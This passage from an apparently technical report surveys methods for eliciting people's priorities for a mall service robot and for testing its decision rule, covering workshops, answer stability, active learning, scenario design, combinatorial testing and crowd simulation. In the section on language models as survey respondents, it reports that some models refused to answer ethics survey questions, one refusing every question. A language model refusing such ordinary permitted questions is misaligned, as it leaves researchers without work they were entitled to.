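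### Asking groups and passers-by

People who discuss a case can discover considerations that a form leaves out. Menon, Carta and colleagues describe a workshop method for this, called EETAS (Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems), in *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*. Teams of four to ten people receive a plain description of a planned robot and a list of principles, such as safety, obedience, privacy and fairness. They invent scenarios in which two principles conflict and can show the balance they prefer by moving sliding bars in a wooden-block-style toy.

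Pairs of teams then swap scenarios. Each team decides whether the other's scenario is realistic, what the robot should do in it, and what would make another behavior acceptable, such as users knowing beforehand how the robot operates. The teams earn points for each step, including three for finding conditions that would make the alternative acceptable to them. A designer learns more from such a condition than from a rank. For example, if a team would accept a longer wait as long as the robot announced it, the designer can add the announcement.

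Menon and colleagues tried the method with fewer than 20 volunteers, of whom 93% had a background in design and 43% in robotics. On a scale from 0 to 5, people without a robotics background rated their understanding of the ethical trade-offs at 2.6 before the workshop and 3.8 afterwards. Ratings from people with a robotics background rose from 3.4 to 4.2. These ratings show that participants felt better informed, but not whether the agreed preferences were what each member wanted or whether other teams would have reached the same agreement. A confident speaker can sway a whole team's answers, so a researcher who needs individual profiles should collect private answers before and after the discussion.

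For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (2026), Mital, Gnisa and colleagues displayed four posters about the humanoid robots Pepper and NAO in a busy public space in Karlsruhe, Germany, for five days. Passers-by could choose one of two actions for each poster and write the action's likely consequences on a note in the matching color. One poster showed a hospital in a pandemic, where a young woman and an elderly man both urgently needed care. Passers-by chose whether NAO should decide who was treated first or wait for a doctor.

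Visitors left 65 notes but often ignored the color code, so the researchers couldn't count the choices. Some visitors wrote that all lives are equal and that the robot should try to save both patients. A few proposed criteria, such as a patient's family role or contribution to society, and several said that a robot should never make such a choice. Many wanted the robot to act at once when a child ran into traffic but hesitated to have it intervene when children were fighting at school, where it might misread the situation. If a ranking form doesn't let people say that the robot shouldn't decide, researchers will count those who hold that view as supporters of some order of priority.

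### Asking the same question again

All these methods rely on people giving the same answer next week as they give today. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using a harder allocation problem than the mall's. They showed people pairs of fictional patients who needed a kidney and asked which patient should receive the only kidney available. The patients differed in such things as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependents and their time on the waiting list.

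Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognize. The researchers designed three of the pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. They measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a pair, so 100% means the answer never changed and 50% means an even split.

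In the larger study, with 52 people in the analysis, stability was at least 99% for the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. In the smaller study, with 19 people, stability was 90% to 95% for the pairs meant to be controversial, though most participants agreed on two of them. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues reported that around 10–18% of answers changed in controversial cases.

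Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual answer. In the larger study, they also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The best predictor of a departure from the usual choice was how close the two patients' scores were under the person's own estimated weights. In Alice's profile, an anxious person in a hurry scores one point higher than someone with a health condition, so her answer there might well vary from day to day, even if she would never hesitate over a gap of five points.

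Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Models of an invented decision-maker who followed one rule perfectly agreed on only 89%, because a model fitted to a single session is imprecise. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how much people differ from each other, because the researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which were more precise than the single-session models.

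This instability affects any test that uses people's answers as the expected answers. Even a robot that always gave each person's usual answer to the controversial kidney questions would match only about 87% of the answers they give on any one day. A robot built to reproduce every answer from one day would match 100% of those answers, but the published averages and spread imply that it would match only about 80% of the answers the same people give on another occasion.

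A match rate therefore can't be more trustworthy than people's agreement with themselves, so a tester should report both figures. That agreement depends on the mix of cases. If nine out of ten questions are as easy as the easy kidney pairs, people will give the same answer on two occasions about 97% of the time, compared with about 90% if half are that easy. None of this affects a test of whether the program follows its rule, because the tester calculates the expected answers for that test from fixed profiles.

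The kidney figures may not hold for decisions about a robot in a mall. The participants were paid online workers, mostly in the United States, with no stake in the outcome, and a wrong choice about a robot loses someone minutes rather than years. People's answers about the robot might be more stable because the questions are easier, or less stable because they care less. Researchers can check by repeating a few questions on another day. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a suitable design, in which participants judge six pairs of patients twice in every session. Someone who gives two different answers within minutes is probably undecided, but someone who answers one way all of one week and the other way all of the next has probably changed their mind, and the robot should update their profile.

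### Letting a program choose the questions

Nobody will answer hundreds of questions to use a mall robot, but a program can pick the few that reveal most about a user's preferences, a method called active learning. If Bob has already put a parent before an elderly person several times, the program would learn little from another such pair, so it looks for one where it can't yet predict his choice. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that this works only if people's preferences are stable, the program assumes the right kind of decision process, and the answers contain little noise.

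One study used simulated respondents to compare random questions with two active methods, which choose later questions based on earlier answers. In one set of tests, the respondents changed their preferences partway through. When the cases had few features, one of the active methods recovered quickly and soon did better than random questions. When the cases had many features and the change was drastic, both active methods did no better than random questions or did worse, because they had relied on answers that no longer applied.

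Random variation in the answers was less harmful. The better of the two methods still beat random questions when respondents were inconsistent only on close calls. When their underlying preferences varied at random, active learning helped only if the variation was small. The kidney study points to a conflict, because the close calls that best show where a person's preference switches from one option to the other are also the questions on which people most often change their answers.

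Asking more questions can't fix a wrong assumption about how people decide. If a respondent checks one feature first and considers others only to break a tie, a program that adds up weights will at best find the least bad set of weights. Keswani and colleagues found that active learning had little or no advantage over random questions in such cases. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation decided in different ways. Some weighed all the features, some ignored most of them to simplify the choice, and some gave each patient points. Six were unsure of their judgments.

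The mall robot's profiles have this limitation. Suppose Alice believes that a health condition should outweigh everything else on the list combined. The highest rank she can give it is 5, and the other five conditions score at least 1 each, so it can at best tie with their total. No profile on this scale can express her view, however many questions she answers. A researcher should therefore hold back some of a person's answers and check whether the fitted profile predicts them. Poor predictions on easy cases suggest that the rule is wrong for that person, while poor predictions only on close calls may just reflect indecision.

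### People who can't fill in a profile

Some of the people most affected by the robot's choice have no profile. A toddler can't rank dispositions, a person with advanced dementia may not understand the questions, and a shopper without the app can't submit answers or report an invisible condition such as heart disease.

A default profile could help, but someone would have to choose its ranks. Menon and colleagues note that the people who readily take part in technology trials tend to be young, male, wealthy and highly educated. They cite a survey on the acceptance of social robots in which only 5% of respondents were over 55. A default that averages app users' preferences could impose their views on the older people most likely to need it. Giving every disposition the same rank isn't neutral either, because it favors whoever has more conditions. The robot could instead ask the person a question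 or two aloud, much as the elevator study's respondents wanted.

When people can't answer at all, a parent or carer usually answers for them, and that person's own interests can influence the answer. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* links efficiency, collaboration and a sense of control to caregivers, and reports that these values mainly concerned the organization's performance and job satisfaction. A carer who says that the robot should first help the resident who needs the least time may be thinking of the shift schedule. A parent with a tired child also has a personal reason to rank small children highly.

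A list of carers' values doesn't show how accurately they would predict a resident's choices. A researcher can measure this by giving cases to residents who can still answer and separately asking their carers to predict the answers. The researcher then needs to compare the carers' accuracy with how often residents agree with their own earlier answers and how often a stranger would guess right. If strangers agree with a resident in 73% of cases, as the models of different people did in the kidney study, a carer who is right 75% of the time is only slightly more accurate than a stranger. The same test works for parents and children old enough to answer. It can't measure accuracy for people with advanced dementia or for infants, because they can't give answers to compare with the predictions.

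Many children can answer for themselves if the question is concrete. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, 273 children aged 4 to 9 heard about someone dividing things unequally, either between two children or between a child and a robot. They judged the unequal division fairer when the robot got less. This suggests that they can distinguish between recipients when judging a described case, though the study didn't ask them whom a robot should help first. In research summarized by HRI Value Compass' *Equity*, an overview of ethical values in human-robot interaction, children said that robots should "treat everyone equally" and not have a favorite child. This view fits badly with a robot that ranks people. But a child who holds it may still want the robot to help a crying toddler first, just as Dana's ranks didn't predict her choice.

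Researchers have also asked older adults directly. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) cites a 2020 study that held focus groups with older people in Flanders on the ethics of care robots. Menon and colleagues built a digital version of EETAS for older adults who are too frail for a workshop or reluctant to join one. Each person watches short videos alone and moves sliders on a screen. In one video, two users ask the robot for help with a task. The robot does the whole task for the user who is struggling and gives only minimal help to the other, who could manage with effort. This scenario is closer to the mall robot's problem than the pill and game surveys are. However, the team recruited its testers through existing contacts, so the trial can't show that frail or reluctant people would manage the tool.

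### Language models in place of respondents

Language models can answer thousands of survey questions at little cost, so they are attractive substitutes for people who are hard to reach. In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) compared six models from 2023 with the 82 people who had answered the text survey about deceptive robots, giving each model each scenario once. All the models that answered opposed lying about the pills, as most people did. In the board games, most people were willing to let the robot play badly so that a frustrated opponent could win, but most of the models insisted on fair play. Claude refused to answer the question about the child learning to swim, and another model, Coral, refused every question.

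GPT-4 came closest to the human majority, differing from it on only two questions, both about losing to a child on purpose. On those, just 54% and 52% of people opposed what GPT-4 recommended. With 82 respondents, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so another sample could easily have produced the opposite majority. Scoring a model against the majority also hides how evenly people were divided on these questions, which a robot's designers need to know and can't learn from a single model answer.

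Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so these results don't show how well a model would do in 2026. Newer models may refuse less and match public opinion more closely. But the mall robot needs Alice's preferences, and even a model that predicts the average shopper perfectly will be wrong about her whenever she differs from the average. It might do better if it were first given some of her answers. A researcher could then test its predictions on the rest and, as with a carer, compare the result with how closely Alice agrees with herself and how closely a stranger agrees with her.

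If a child or a person with dementia can't give any answers, a model's prediction can't be checked against them, and it isn't based on knowing the person, as a parent's or carer's would be. It is safer to use a model to test a questionnaire before people see it. If the model's answer flips when the researcher swaps the order of two people in a question or replaces "elderly" with "aged 70", the wording is worth reviewing, and the researcher can then test it on a few real respondents.

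## Writing the scenarios and choosing which to run

Once users have given their preferences, the tester writes scenarios in which those preferences conflict. A scenario needs enough detail for two testers to run it the same way and agree on the right decision. "A mother and an old man both want the robot" is too vague, because the decision can depend on whether the mother is in a hurry, whom the robot is already serving and what each person has told it.

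### What goes into a scenario

Written out in full, the scene with Alice and Bob looks like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | A busy mall, with the bathroom two minutes away and the pharmacy six |
| People | Alice, her small child, and Bob |
| Requests | Alice wants to go to the bathroom, Bob to the pharmacy |
| True statuses | Alice: small child, urgency. Bob: elderly |
| Declared statuses | The same |
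| Robot's current task | Guiding Alice; it can stop safely |
| What is at stake | The child may have an accident; Bob has to stand for longer |
| What the robot can't know | How long Bob can comfortably stand |
| Expected answer | Stay with Alice, by agreement |

The table lists both declared and true statuses because the robot acts on what people declare, which may be false. The stakes have their own row because a status includes only the facts the decision rule uses. Bob's status is "elderly" whether he is fit or can barely stand, but waiting is far worse for him if he can barely stand.

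The expected answer should record both whom the robot serves and how it reaches that decision. Suppose Carla, who uses a wheelchair, interrupts Bob, and each ranks their own condition above the other's. Their profiles yield no agreement, so Bob keeps the robot by default. If Bob interrupts Carla instead, there is still no agreement, but Carla keeps the robot. A tester who records only "no agreement" will miss that the robot serves a different person in each case.

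One scene can also be a template for many. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of detail in *RoboVAST*, a framework for testing mobile robots in simulation. An abstract scenario names the things that can vary and the constraints between them. A logical scenario adds a range for each. In the mall, for example, the pharmacy might be one to ten minutes away. A concrete scenario fixes every value so a computer can run it. The constraints rule out impossible cases, such as a destination the robot can't reach on the given map.

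If the robot will work in more than one place, the scenarios should vary the place too. Memon and colleagues ran the same 45 pairs of invented users in an airport and in a hospital, and 16 of the pairs got different results in the two places.

### An example set for a mall

The set below adds four people to Alice, Bob and Carla. Erik is a carer out with his mother, who has dementia. Mia is five and has lost her parents. Gita, who walks with a stick, doesn't have the app and hasn't asked the robot for anything, so she is a bystander.

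| Robot is serving | Who else needs something | What is at stake | Answer under the self-negotiation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, with her child and in a hurry | Bob wants to go to the pharmacy | The child may have an accident; Bob has to stand | Alice |
| Bob | Carla wants to find the elevator | Carla may miss the only accessible bus | Bob, by default |
| Erik, who is taking his mother to the exit | Bob wants to go to the pharmacy | Erik's mother may wander off while they wait | Bob |
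| Bob | Mia is crying and asks for her mother | Mia may leave the mall alone | None |
| Carla, to an elevator with room for one wheelchair and the robot | Gita is already waiting for the elevator | Gita has to stand until it returns | None |

Erik's case shows a gap in the list of conditions. Alice's status includes her child's need because being with a small child is a condition, but Erik's status doesn't include his mother's needs because "elderly" and "health condition" describe the person making the request. He has no condition of his own, so he scores 0, and any user with a single condition can take the robot from him because every rank is at least 1. A designer could fix this by adding a condition for people looking after an adult.

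The rule doesn't cover Mia or Gita. The robot that Reichert and colleagues describe serves registered customers, so a request from anyone else never reaches the negotiation. The expected answers must therefore come from the mall's own rules. For example, the mall could require the robot to call staff and stay with a lost child until staff arrive, and to let people who are already waiting use the elevator first.

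### Cases that simple test sets miss

Reichert and colleagues ran 90 test cases, each with two users who had complete profiles, told the robot the truth, and had errands it could safely drop. A robot could pass all 90 and still fail in situations common in a real mall.

Suppose the robot has stopped for Mia and is leading her to the information desk when a shopper interrupts. Mia has no profile. She also has no status, because the condition applies to someone with a small child, not to the child. If the program fills in a missing profile with a 3 for every disposition, the shopper's first condition scores 3 against Mia's 0, and the robot abandons her. If the program fills in zeros, no offer can score above zero, so nobody can take the robot from her. Both defaults look harmless in the code, but running a scenario with a missing profile shows which one the programmer chose.

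The same scene tests whether the robot recognizes tasks that it can't safely interrupt. The tester can repeat the interruption before the robot sets off with Mia, when they are halfway to the desk, and when they are a few meters from it. The robot should stay with her every time. With Carla, the right decision can depend on where they are, since the robot could leave her in a wide corridor but not when she is halfway into the elevator.

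Some users have needs that aren't visible. Farid, for example, is forty and looks healthy but has heart disease. He interrupts while the robot is guiding Alice and her child, who are in no hurry this time. By Alice's ranks, he goes first by 5 to 4 if he mentions his illness, but if he doesn't, the robot stays with Alice. The program has still worked correctly, since it used all the information it had. By running both versions, a tester can learn how much the system disadvantages people who prefer to keep their health private.

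A dishonest user can exploit the same gap. The mall robot can check some emergencies, but it cannot check whether a shopper is in a hurry, because shoppers have no boarding pass to scan. A teenager who falsely claims to be in a hurry would take the robot from Erik and his mother. The robot could not tell this claim from a true one, so no decision rule can be right in both cases. The tester can still measure how many people lose the robot to a liar, and whether giving less weight to unverified claims would protect more people than it harms.

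Bob and Carla each rank their own condition highest, so the outcome of their conflict depends heavily on the default rule the robot applies when users don't agree. If negotiations in a mall failed as often as in RobEthiChor's tests, about a quarter of the time, and the default was a queue, arrival time would settle about a quarter of all conflicts, whatever users had put in their profiles.

A third user can create the cycles described earlier, but can also cause a simpler failure. The robot's software holds data for only two users at a time, so if Carla speaks up while the robot is still deciding between Alice and Bob, there is nowhere to store her data. A test will show whether the robot makes her wait, ignores her or overwrites Bob's data with hers.

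When a law or safety rule applies, the users' profiles should not change what the robot does. The tester can check this by running one scenario with very different profiles. If the fire alarm sounds, the robot should start its evacuation duties whether Alice ranks urgency at 1 or at 5, even in the middle of a negotiation. In a more demanding test, the rule conflicts with what every user wants. Alice and Bob might both prefer the robot to leave Mia and help them, but it should still follow the rule about lost children.

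### The same request from a resident and a visitor

A useful way to test a robot is to change only the person who makes a request, as an entry to a 2023 robot ethics competition does. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, propose a robot that can refuse requests, much as a guide dog refuses an unsafe command. In one scenario, Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression, misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. The robot offers him chewing gum, and when he insists on the bag, it infers that he wants to smoke.

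The robot then compares this with its standing objectives, which include Mohammed's physical and mental health. Fetching the bag could harm his lungs, but a blunt refusal could worsen his depression. So the robot refuses and suggests that he meditate, chew gum or talk to a nurse. If a visitor makes the same request, the robot says only that smoking is not allowed.

The robot refuses both people, so the first test Paster and colleagues propose can't distinguish how it treats them. In that simulation, the robot reports only whether it fetches the bag or disobeys. The expected answer would also have to include the robot's explanation and the alternatives it offers. Their second proposal, a video game in which one player acts as the resident and another as the robot, would capture these. It would measure how long the players take to resolve the request and how satisfied the resident is. The entry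 contains no results from either test.

People could also reasonably disagree about the expected answer. The home forbids smoking but doesn't forbid having a bag, and Paster and colleagues acknowledge that Mohammed may just want his phone, and that he might prefer to smoke if the choice were entirely his. A fuller set of scenarios would therefore vary what is in the bag, what the robot knows about it and whether Mohammed plans to go outside. It would also include a scene in which the visitor is standing next to him, because a refusal that mentions his lungs would reveal his medical history to the visitor. The design gives no guidance for cases where Mohammed and the visitor want different things at the same time, which Paster and colleagues list among its weaknesses.

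### How many cases there are

Reichert and colleagues gave their invented users up to ten possible conditions. Each condition is true or false, so one user can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 statuses. If two users have fixed profiles and either can interrupt the other, the number of cases is

2 × 1,024 × 1,024 = 2,097,152.

At 1.5 seconds per decision, running all the cases one after another would take about 36 days. But starting the software components for the interrupting user takes about one second of each decision, and the rule itself needs only a few additions. A program that applies the rule to a million cases per second would finish in about two seconds.

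A tester can therefore check the rule completely for a given pair of profiles. Reichert and colleagues worked out 90 expected answers by hand, but nobody can do that for two million. A second program, written independently from the same description of the rule, can produce them instead.

The ten conditions affect only six dispositions, but merging cases to reduce the work can hide different outcomes, because the number of conditions also determines when the robot stops negotiating. Suppose "elderly" and "frail" both activate the disposition toward elderly people. Bob's score is then the same with either condition or both. If Alice has a health condition and a small child and interrupts Bob, the published formula ends the negotiation after her first offer when Bob has one condition. When he has two, Alice can make a second offer, which wins. Bob would therefore lose the robot if he were frail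 as well as elderly, and a tester who had merged the two cases would miss this.

The number of cases grows quickly when profiles vary or there is a third user. Six dispositions with five ranks each allow 15,625 profiles. Combining every pair of profiles with the 8,192 cases of the original six-condition example makes two trillion cases, which would take 23 days to run at a million per second. Even with fixed profiles, three users with ten conditions each and six possible orders of arrival have 6.4 billion cases, which would take about 300 years at 1.5 seconds each.

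RobEthiChor has 27 conditions, so one user can have over 134 million statuses and two users about 18 quadrillion combinations. Many of these are impossible, such as a user who is both a child and elderly. None of the invented users in RobEthiChor's tests had more than eight active conditions. With that limit, each user has 3.5 million possible statuses and two users have about 12 trillion combinations. A program checking a million combinations per second could finish in 142 days, or in a few days if the work were split across several dozen computers.

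Simulating the whole encounter takes far more computing time. Pasch and colleagues ran 5,480 concrete navigation scenarios 20 times each, which took about seven hours on a cluster with up to 1,920 processors. At that pace, running each of the 2.1 million mall cases once would take about six days, and running each 20 times would take about four months. Repeated runs are necessary because simulated sensors and movements vary from run to run. Repetition also separates scenarios that always fail from those that fail occasionally. In the safety tests, 94% of the failed runs came from scenarios that failed all 20 times.

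Pasch and colleagues define coverage as the share of valid scenarios that the tester has run. Coverage of 100% can still mislead, because it accounts only for the conditions on the list. A tester could run all 2.1 million cases without finding the problem with Erik's mother.

### Pairwise sets and random samples

When testing every combination of conditions would take too long, the tester can instead cover all combinations of a few conditions at a time. Pairwise testing covers all four cases for every two conditions: both true, both false, and each true without the other. *SeqTG* (2026), which presents a new method for generating such tests, notes that pairwise testing is particularly popular in industry.

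Surprisingly few tests are enough. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for conditions that are true or false. To cover every pair among k conditions, a tester needs the smallest number n for which

C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. For n = 8, this gives C(7, 4) = 35. Eight tests therefore cover every pair among the 20 conditions of two mall users, and also cover each condition in combination with who interrupts whom. SageMath's *Covering arrays*, the documentation of a mathematics program, includes a computer check of an eight-test set for 20 conditions. Two RobEthiChor users have 54 conditions between them and need nine tests.

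In the first test, every condition is false. The tester then makes each condition true in four of the other seven tests, choosing a different four for each condition. Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so any two conditions are both true in at least one test. Because no two sets are identical, each of the two is also true in at least one test where the other is false.

These eight tests describe unusual people, though. Each user has five of the ten conditions on average, and every pair of conditions, however implausible, occurs together in at least one test. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that generate such test sets, including ACTS and PICT, which let a tester exclude impossible pairs. *SeqTG* notes that finding the smallest set under such constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly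 in every case, but a somewhat larger set is usually good enough.

Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to trigger a fault. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, summarizes studies in which most software failures involved only one or two conditions, and nearly all involved six or fewer. It therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six conditions. Two users with eight yes-or-no conditions each give 65,536 possible cases. Lawrence and colleagues put the smallest set that covers all combinations of six of these 16 conditions at between 120 and 179 tests.

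Combination testing can miss some failures of a rule that adds up ranks. One example is the fault described earlier, in which the robot stops negotiating before it mentions Alice's child. In the six-condition version, this happens when the robot is serving Bob, Bob is elderly and has none of the other five conditions, and Alice has both a health condition and a small child. The fault depends on nine facts, so a test set that covers every combination of six may not include it. Checking every case is safer for the rule itself and takes little computing time. Combination testing is more useful in the full simulator, where the tester also has to vary factors such as distance, lighting and crowding.

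Random sampling lets the tester estimate how common failures are. If n random cases produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. But random sampling doesn't guarantee that any particular combination will be tested. If every condition is as likely to be true as false, the nine facts occur together in one of every 512 cases. A sample of 1,000 cases has a 14% chance of missing that combination, while a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include it.

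That rate holds only for the kind of people in the sample. If coin tosses decide the six conditions, the average visitor has three of them, probably far more than the average visitor to a real mall. To estimate how often the robot would fail in practice, the tester has to assign conditions at realistic frequencies and preserve the correlations between them, such as between old age and poor health. But a realistic sample will contain very few lost children, so the tester should add such cases by hand and report their results separately.

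Testers of self-driving cars sometimes combine the two methods. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure that first covers combinations of value ranges and then draws exact values from each range, often with the frequencies seen in the real world. The procedure next groups similar cases and keeps one representative hazardous scenario from each group. In the mall, the ranges could be short, medium and long walks to the pharmacy.

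### Adaptive search with SEED-SET

Adaptive search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the defense company Saab, apply it to ethical testing in *SEED-SET*. They designed the method for systems that are expensive to test and have no agreed list of right answers.

One of their tasks is to decide where to install small generators in a power grid. A scenario says which of 20 places get one and sets a limit on the reactive power each may supply, which makes 40 values in total. The search works as follows:

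1. A first model learns to predict measurable outcomes from a scenario, such as the cost of the plan and how well it serves neglected areas.
2. A second model learns to predict how much a stakeholder would approve of those outcomes. It works from pairwise choices, in which a judge sees the outcomes of two scenarios and picks one.
3. An acquisition rule picks the next pair of scenarios. It adds up how much a pair would teach the first model, how much it would teach the second, and how highly the second model expects the judge to rate the outcomes.
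4. The system simulates the pair with the highest total, asks the judge to choose, updates both models and repeats the process.

Both models are Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each untested scenario a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The first two parts of the acquisition rule direct the search toward scenarios with uncertain predictions, and the third directs it toward what the stakeholder cares about. Using two models also makes learning easier, because the judge's choices depend on four outcomes instead of 40 separate values.

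Parashar and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task:

| Task | What varies | Outcomes | What the judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, in a small and a large version | Location and limits of generators | Even voltage, cost, service to neglected areas, resilience | Good service to neglected areas, then low cost |
| Fire rescue by drone | Position of buildings, density of trees | Damage from fire retardant, damage from fire, risk of spread | More retardant damage and a higher risk of spread |
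| Traffic routing | Start and destination | Closeness to schools and pedestrians, length of route | Routes that are longer and closer to them |

In the fire and routing tasks, the judge ranks worse outcomes higher because the aim is to find scenarios that are hard for the system. In the power grid task, the aim is to find good plans. Anyone using the method on a mall robot would have to choose between these aims, since a search for good decisions would steer away from the failures.

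The researchers compared SEED-SET with random sampling, with a single model that predicts the judge's choice directly from the scenario, and with two methods that learn a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios. On the small grid, they also tested it against four versions of a method that learns preferences and runs experiments in separate stages. SEED-SET did best in each comparison. It produced up to twice as many optimal test cases as the other methods and covered 1.25 times as much of the search space. The single model beat random sampling on the small grid but failed on the large one. In the fire task, removing the judge's predicted approval from the acquisition rule reduced performance more than removing its two uncertainty terms.

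GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, made these comparisons in place of human judges, following written instructions about what to prefer. The researchers then scored each scenario with a formula that approximates those instructions, such as service to neglected areas minus half the cost. The results therefore show that the search is good at finding scenarios that fit the instructions. Changing the model or the wording in the fire task made little difference to the scores, but a model that consistently follows stated criteria may still judge differently from the people it replaces. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* explains that people become tired and inconsistent after hundreds or thousands of comparisons, and that the researchers have yet to study whether the scenarios help people make real decisions.

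Another test used data on real travelers between Sydney and Melbourne. The language model received 12 of them as examples and then judged which of two invented travelers was more likely to fly. The invented travelers it picked resembled the real air passengers in travel time and group size, but their average wait was 87 minutes instead of 47. Parashar and colleagues attribute the difference to their simulator, which produced long waits too often. A search can choose only from the scenarios its simulator generates, so someone testing a mall robot would need to check those scenarios against real visitors.

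The method also relies on assumptions that might not hold in a mall. The judge has to be truthful and have fixed preferences. The model can handle some random inconsistency, but not a lasting change of mind. The tester has to list every relevant outcome in advance. If the list includes users' waiting times but not what happens to bystanders, nothing directs the search toward scenarios in which Gita suffers. The models also assume that a small change has a similar effect in every scenario, but one extra condition can leave the mall robot's decision unchanged in one case and reverse it in another.

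None of the tasks involves a robot that chooses between people who ask for help, so SEED-SET's value for service robots remains to be shown. A program can completely check the decision rule on its own, so SEED-SET would be most useful where each test needs a full simulation or a human judge. For a first trial, researchers could plant a known fault in a simulated mall robot, such as leaving Mia halfway to the information desk, and compare how many runs SEED-SET and random sampling need to find it.

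## Simulating the robot and the people around it

A simulation can have up to four layers: the decision rule, the software that runs it, the robot's body and sensors, and the people around the robot. A tester can work out that the decision rule gives Mia a score of 0 with a few lines of arithmetic, but needs a simulated robot that travels to see it leave her halfway to the information desk. Each added layer can expose new faults, but it also takes time to build and adds assumptions that may be wrong.

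### What each layer can expose

Running the decision rule alone is enough to find a cycle among three users, or a negotiation that stops before it mentions Alice's child.

Adding the robot's software introduces timing and data-handling faults. Reichert and colleagues' program has to load Bob's data when he interrupts and delete one user's data after the decision. If the negotiation starts before the data is ready, Bob enters it with an empty status. If the program shuts down the wrong components, it deletes the data of the person the robot is about to serve. A tester can provoke such faults without a simulated mall by sending messages in an awkward order, for example by having Bob withdraw his request while his data is still loading.

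The robot's body and sensors matter once it has to gather information for itself. A robot can't tell that Alice has a small child with her if the child is standing behind her. It might also fail to recognize Carla as a person because she is sitting down, or lose Alice in a crowd and continue to the bathroom without her. A simulation shows such faults only if its sensors have realistic limits. *Simulators for Mobile Social Robots* (Kaur, Liu and Shi, 2022) therefore calls for simulators that reproduce each sensor's range, noise and delay. It also points out that a simulator that draws people as circles can't test whether a robot recognizes faces or gestures.

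Simulating people exposes faults that arise from how they respond to the robot. For example, the robot may block a corridor while it decides, drive too fast for Bob to follow, or keep going after Alice's child has stopped at a shop window.

A simulation can look realistic and still leave out most of how people respond to a robot. Reichert and colleagues simulated TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, in Gazebo, a popular 3D simulator. They placed it in front of two rooms, one for each request, so its destination showed whom it had chosen. The robot chose before it moved, and the researchers took their results from its logs. They disconnected Gazebo to measure how fast it decided. As far as the published description shows, Alice and Bob existed only as profiles and statuses, and nobody in the scene followed the robot, got tired or complained. The set-up can show that a decision changes where the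 robot goes, but the match rate measures how the rule and the software perform.

When the body does matter, the result can depend on which body and which building the tester simulates. In *Beyond Isolation*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran navigation programs on wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots in 170 simulated environments, half of them artificial and half scanned from real buildings. The programs performed differently on different bodies, and they performed worse in the scanned buildings. A robot that does well in an artificial mall may therefore do worse in a scan of a real one, and its results in the scan may still differ from its results in the mall itself.

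Moving from simulation to hardware is harder still, and Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, count it among the field's persistent problems. But Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *NavIsaacLab*, trained a navigation program in their simulator and then ran it successfully on a physical robot.

### How simulated people move

Most simulated pedestrians follow one of two sets of rules. The social force model treats a walker as an object that forces push and pull. The destination pulls, while other people, walls and the robot push. In a simple version,

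acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + sum of the pushes,

where τ is the time the walker takes to adjust, and each push fades with distance. As an illustration, suppose Bob wants to walk at 0.8 meters per second and τ is half a second. A robot standing directly in his way pushes back at 4 m/s² on contact, and the push halves with every 20 centimeters of distance. Bob comes to rest where the pull of 1.6 m/s² equals the push, about 26 centimeters from the robot. If he wanted to walk twice as fast, he would stop 6 centimeters away. In this model, people in a hurry crowd the robot, and a designer who wants an elderly walker has little to adjust except the speed and the strength of the pushes.

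*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes a typical use of the model. The simulated pedestrians walk to random destinations, and the test scenes include a hospital and an office. The paper states that this set-up guarantees crowd interactions close to real ones, but people in a hospital queue at reception, wait outside treatment rooms and turn back when they realize they are lost.

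The other common set of rules is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, which gives each walker half the responsibility for avoiding a collision. If Bob and the robot are on course to overlap by 30 centimeters, he plans to move 15 centimeters aside and assumes that the robot will do the rest. A robot that runs a different program may not move aside. Bob then ends up making nearly the whole detour, because he recalculates many times a second and takes on half of the remaining overlap each time. The pedestrians in *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) cooperate with the robot this way by default, but a tester can switch this off.

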